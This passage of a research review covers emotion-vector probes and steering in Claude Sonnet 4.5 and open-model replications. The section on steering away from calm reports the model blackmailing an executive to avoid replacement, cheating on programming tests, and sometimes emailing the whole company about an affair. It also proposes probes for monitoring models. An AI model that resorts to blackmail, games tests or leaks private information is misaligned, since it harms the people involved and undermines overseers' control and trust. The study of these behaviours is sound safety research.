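| "Feeling sad" | 2 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| "Not feeling sad" | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.02 |

In this invented example, the activation grows from length 20 to length 100. Later components add sadness to the first version and don't change it in the second. A researcher who saw only the cosines would probably think that "not" had removed the sadness. To check this, she would have to compare the unscaled contributions of the middle layers and then intervene on them.

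### Emotions that a speaker hides

Suppressing anger often means feeling it and hiding it. The researchers looked for this too, by generating dialogues in which a speaker has one emotion and displays another. They used 210 combinations of 15 emotions, with 100 dialogues for each combination, and computed vectors for the hidden emotion by the same method as before.

The new vectors respond when an emotion is implied but not expressed, as when someone with good reason to be angry says "I am not angry". Sofroniew and colleagues therefore call them emotion deflection vectors. When users insulted the model and it replied calmly, the anger deflection vector was active on the reply, but the original anger vector was not.

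Deflection vectors have very low similarity to the corresponding story vectors. About 80 percent of their length remains even after removing the components that explain 99 percent of the variation among the story vectors. Hidden anger is therefore not the negative end of the anger vector. If it were, the two anger vectors would point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity close to −1.

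In steering experiments, adding the sadness deflection vector also had a different effect from subtracting the ordinary sadness vector. The researchers wrote a scene in which a man named David grieves for his grandmother and a friend offers help. When they added the deflection vector, David said he was fine and needed to be alone. When they subtracted the ordinary sadness vector, he expressed the opposite emotion instead of concealing his sadness, saying he was excited and glad to see his friend.

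Steering with the deflection vectors had little effect on how often the model blackmailed someone. The researchers take this as evidence that the vectors represent the act of deflecting an emotion rather than a hidden emotional state.

### Single tokens and whole conversations

The emotion vectors track the emotion that is relevant to the current or upcoming words. This tends to be the user's emotion when the model reads a user's message, the Assistant's when it writes a reply, and the character's when it writes a story. In eight prompts where the user and the Assistant should have different emotions, the scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those just before the reply. The scores during the reply correlated more strongly with those just before it (r = 0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

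An average over a whole conversation therefore mixes several people's emotions. Suppose a panicking user writes 200 tokens that each score −0.03 for calm, and the Assistant replies with 300 tokens that each score +0.01. The average is −0.006, although the Assistant's tokens are all on the calm side. Averaging over only the Assistant's turns, as the researchers did to rank transcripts, avoids this problem but doesn't separate the Assistant from the characters it writes about. In one transcript, the "guilty" vector was active while the model wrote a monologue for a fictional AI.

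Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state, present even when the speaker is discussing something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues where the speaker's emotion was expressed, hidden or irrelevant to the topic. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. They conclude that if a lasting state exists, it is either non-linear or stored in a form that the attention heads retrieve when needed. The average of a linear probe would measure either one poorly.

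Taking the highest score instead of the average can also mislead, because the peak often falls on a token with no conceptual content. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built the same 171 vectors for Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, and ran them over 47,274 documents. At least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on such tokens. Even when a document contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time.

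### The preference experiment

The best evidence about the vectors' orientation comes from an experiment on the model's preferences. The researchers wrote 64 activities, from helpful tasks to serious crimes, and asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and scored the tokens that described the activity.

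Across the 64 activities, scores for "blissful" correlated with Elo at 0.71, and scores for "hostile" at −0.74. Here are five of the activities.

| Activity | Elo | Blissful | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting uncertainty or possible error | 2885 | +0.004 | −0.008 |
| Comforting someone who is struggling | 2355 | +0.013 | −0.017 |
| Organizing information into folders | 1497 | +0.008 | −0.013 |
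| Working on something boring | 1159 | +0.023 | −0.024 |
| Defrauding elderly people | 583 | −0.009 | +0.022 |

The "hostile" score is negative for 41 of the 64 activities, including most of the routine office tasks. This probably doesn't mean that the model suppresses hostility when it thinks about those tasks. Boring work has the second most negative score, lower than comforting someone, although the model strongly prefers comforting. The scores predict preferences well on average, but neither the sign nor the size of a single score is reliable.

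To test whether the vectors also influence preferences, the researchers steered half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo of the steered activities by 212 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would now win about 77 percent of its comparisons with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotion vectors, a vector's steering effect and its original correlation with preference had a correlation of 0.85. If steering only confused the model, we wouldn't expect such an orderly pattern.

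These results support the orientation of the vectors. Adding the "blissful" vector raises the model's preference for an activity, and adding the "hostile" vector lowers it. The results also support comparing scores between activities. But they provide no evidence about what a score of zero means, because adding 0.1 to every "hostile" score would leave the correlation at −0.74. The changes in Elo came from adding the vectors, so they aren't evidence about the effect of a score that is negative when no vector has been added.

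The steering was also much stronger than any activation the model produced without it. The researchers added a vector half as long as a typical activation, while the highest "blissful" score for any activity was 0.038. If these scores are cosine similarities, the added vector was about 13 times as large as the "blissful" component for that activity. At this strength, the response could stop being about the activity. When steered with "blissful" and asked to describe defrauding elderly people, the model wrote about brightening someone's day. At a strength of 0.3, the response still referred to the fraud but called it "delightful and heartwarming", which fits the idea that the vector changes how the model evaluates an activity.

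Here too, reading and steering gave different results. The correlations with preference were about the same in all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. Much of the effect may also be due to pleasantness in general, because a vector's correlation with preference rose with the pleasantness of its emotion (r = 0.76).

### Steering away from calm

The study contains more direct evidence about the negative end of "calm". In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the situation as a test. They pushed the model's activations by 5 percent of their typical length.

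| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Results were similar on programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. The model cheated about 65 percent of the time when steered strongly away from "calm" and about 10 percent of the time when steered strongly towards it.

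Steering in the negative direction therefore changes the model's behavior, and naturally occurring negative scores may be informative too. When the researchers subtracted twice as much "calm", the model often told the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing the executive. In unsteered runs, the model did the same in the unusual cases where its "calm" score was negative.

The experiment shows that a lack of calm contributes to blackmail, but steering alone can't establish that any component suppresses calm when the model blackmails someone. The effects of other emotions also don't follow a simple rule based on sign. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model became more confident and had fewer moral reservations.

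Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes the programming tasks and a test of sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues applied their probes to transcripts from these and other evaluations, and they suggest using the probes to monitor models after release. A spike in the desperation or anger probe could trigger a closer check of the output. The threshold for a spike would have to be set from probe values in ordinary conversations, since zero is not a meaningful cutoff on these scales.

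### Replications in open models

Several researchers have found similar vectors in other models. Hollowell followed the original procedure as closely as possible, using 205,200 new stories written by Sonnet 4.5. As in the original study, the first principal component of the 171 vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Sonnet 4.5. The second component correlated with human ratings of arousal, or intensity, about as strongly as in the original (0.67 against 0.66). But this correlation appeared only with the full set of emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

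*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) extended the comparison to six Gemma 2 models and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 with pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 for Apertus-8B, although Gemma represented pleasantness in early layers and Apertus built it up gradually. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used the distances between representations in three other models and also found that pleasantness and arousal organised the representations.

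These results replicate how the emotions are arranged relative to each other. Adding the same vector to all 171 emotion vectors would move the zero point but leave their principal components unchanged, so the agreement doesn't help interpret negative scores. Sofroniew and colleagues also didn't state which end of each component is positive, so Hollowell set the signs using emotions chosen in advance, such as "cheerful" for the positive end and "miserable" for the negative.

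Hollowell also found much of the arrangement in Gemma's token embeddings, where the correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48 before any layer had processed the text. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treat the arrangement as a basic check on their vectors. Hollowell did not try to replicate the steering experiments.

### What a list of 171 words leaves out

One objection is that the probes can detect only what people thought to look for. The researchers chose the 171 words, and the human ratings they used to interpret the components cover only 45 of them. Because the vectors sum to zero, they span at most 170 dimensions. Each Gemma 2 27B activation has 4,608 entries, so the model's emotion vectors span less than 4 percent of the dimensions. An activation can change in the remaining dimensions without affecting any of the 171 projections.

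This limitation matters in practice because the deflection vectors carry information about emotions but lie mostly outside the space of the original vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have missed representations that are specific to the Assistant or that remain active throughout a conversation. The model could therefore score low on every probe and still represent emotions.

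*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) instead criticises the researchers' claim that the model has "functional emotions". In humans, the same emotion can have quite different neural signatures, whereas the study found one consistent direction for each. Biological emotions also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, but the vectors affect the model's output without doing this. These are reasonable objections to the name, but they don't undermine the steering results. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves say that their findings don't show that the model feels anything, and that its emotion concepts may work very differently from human emotions.
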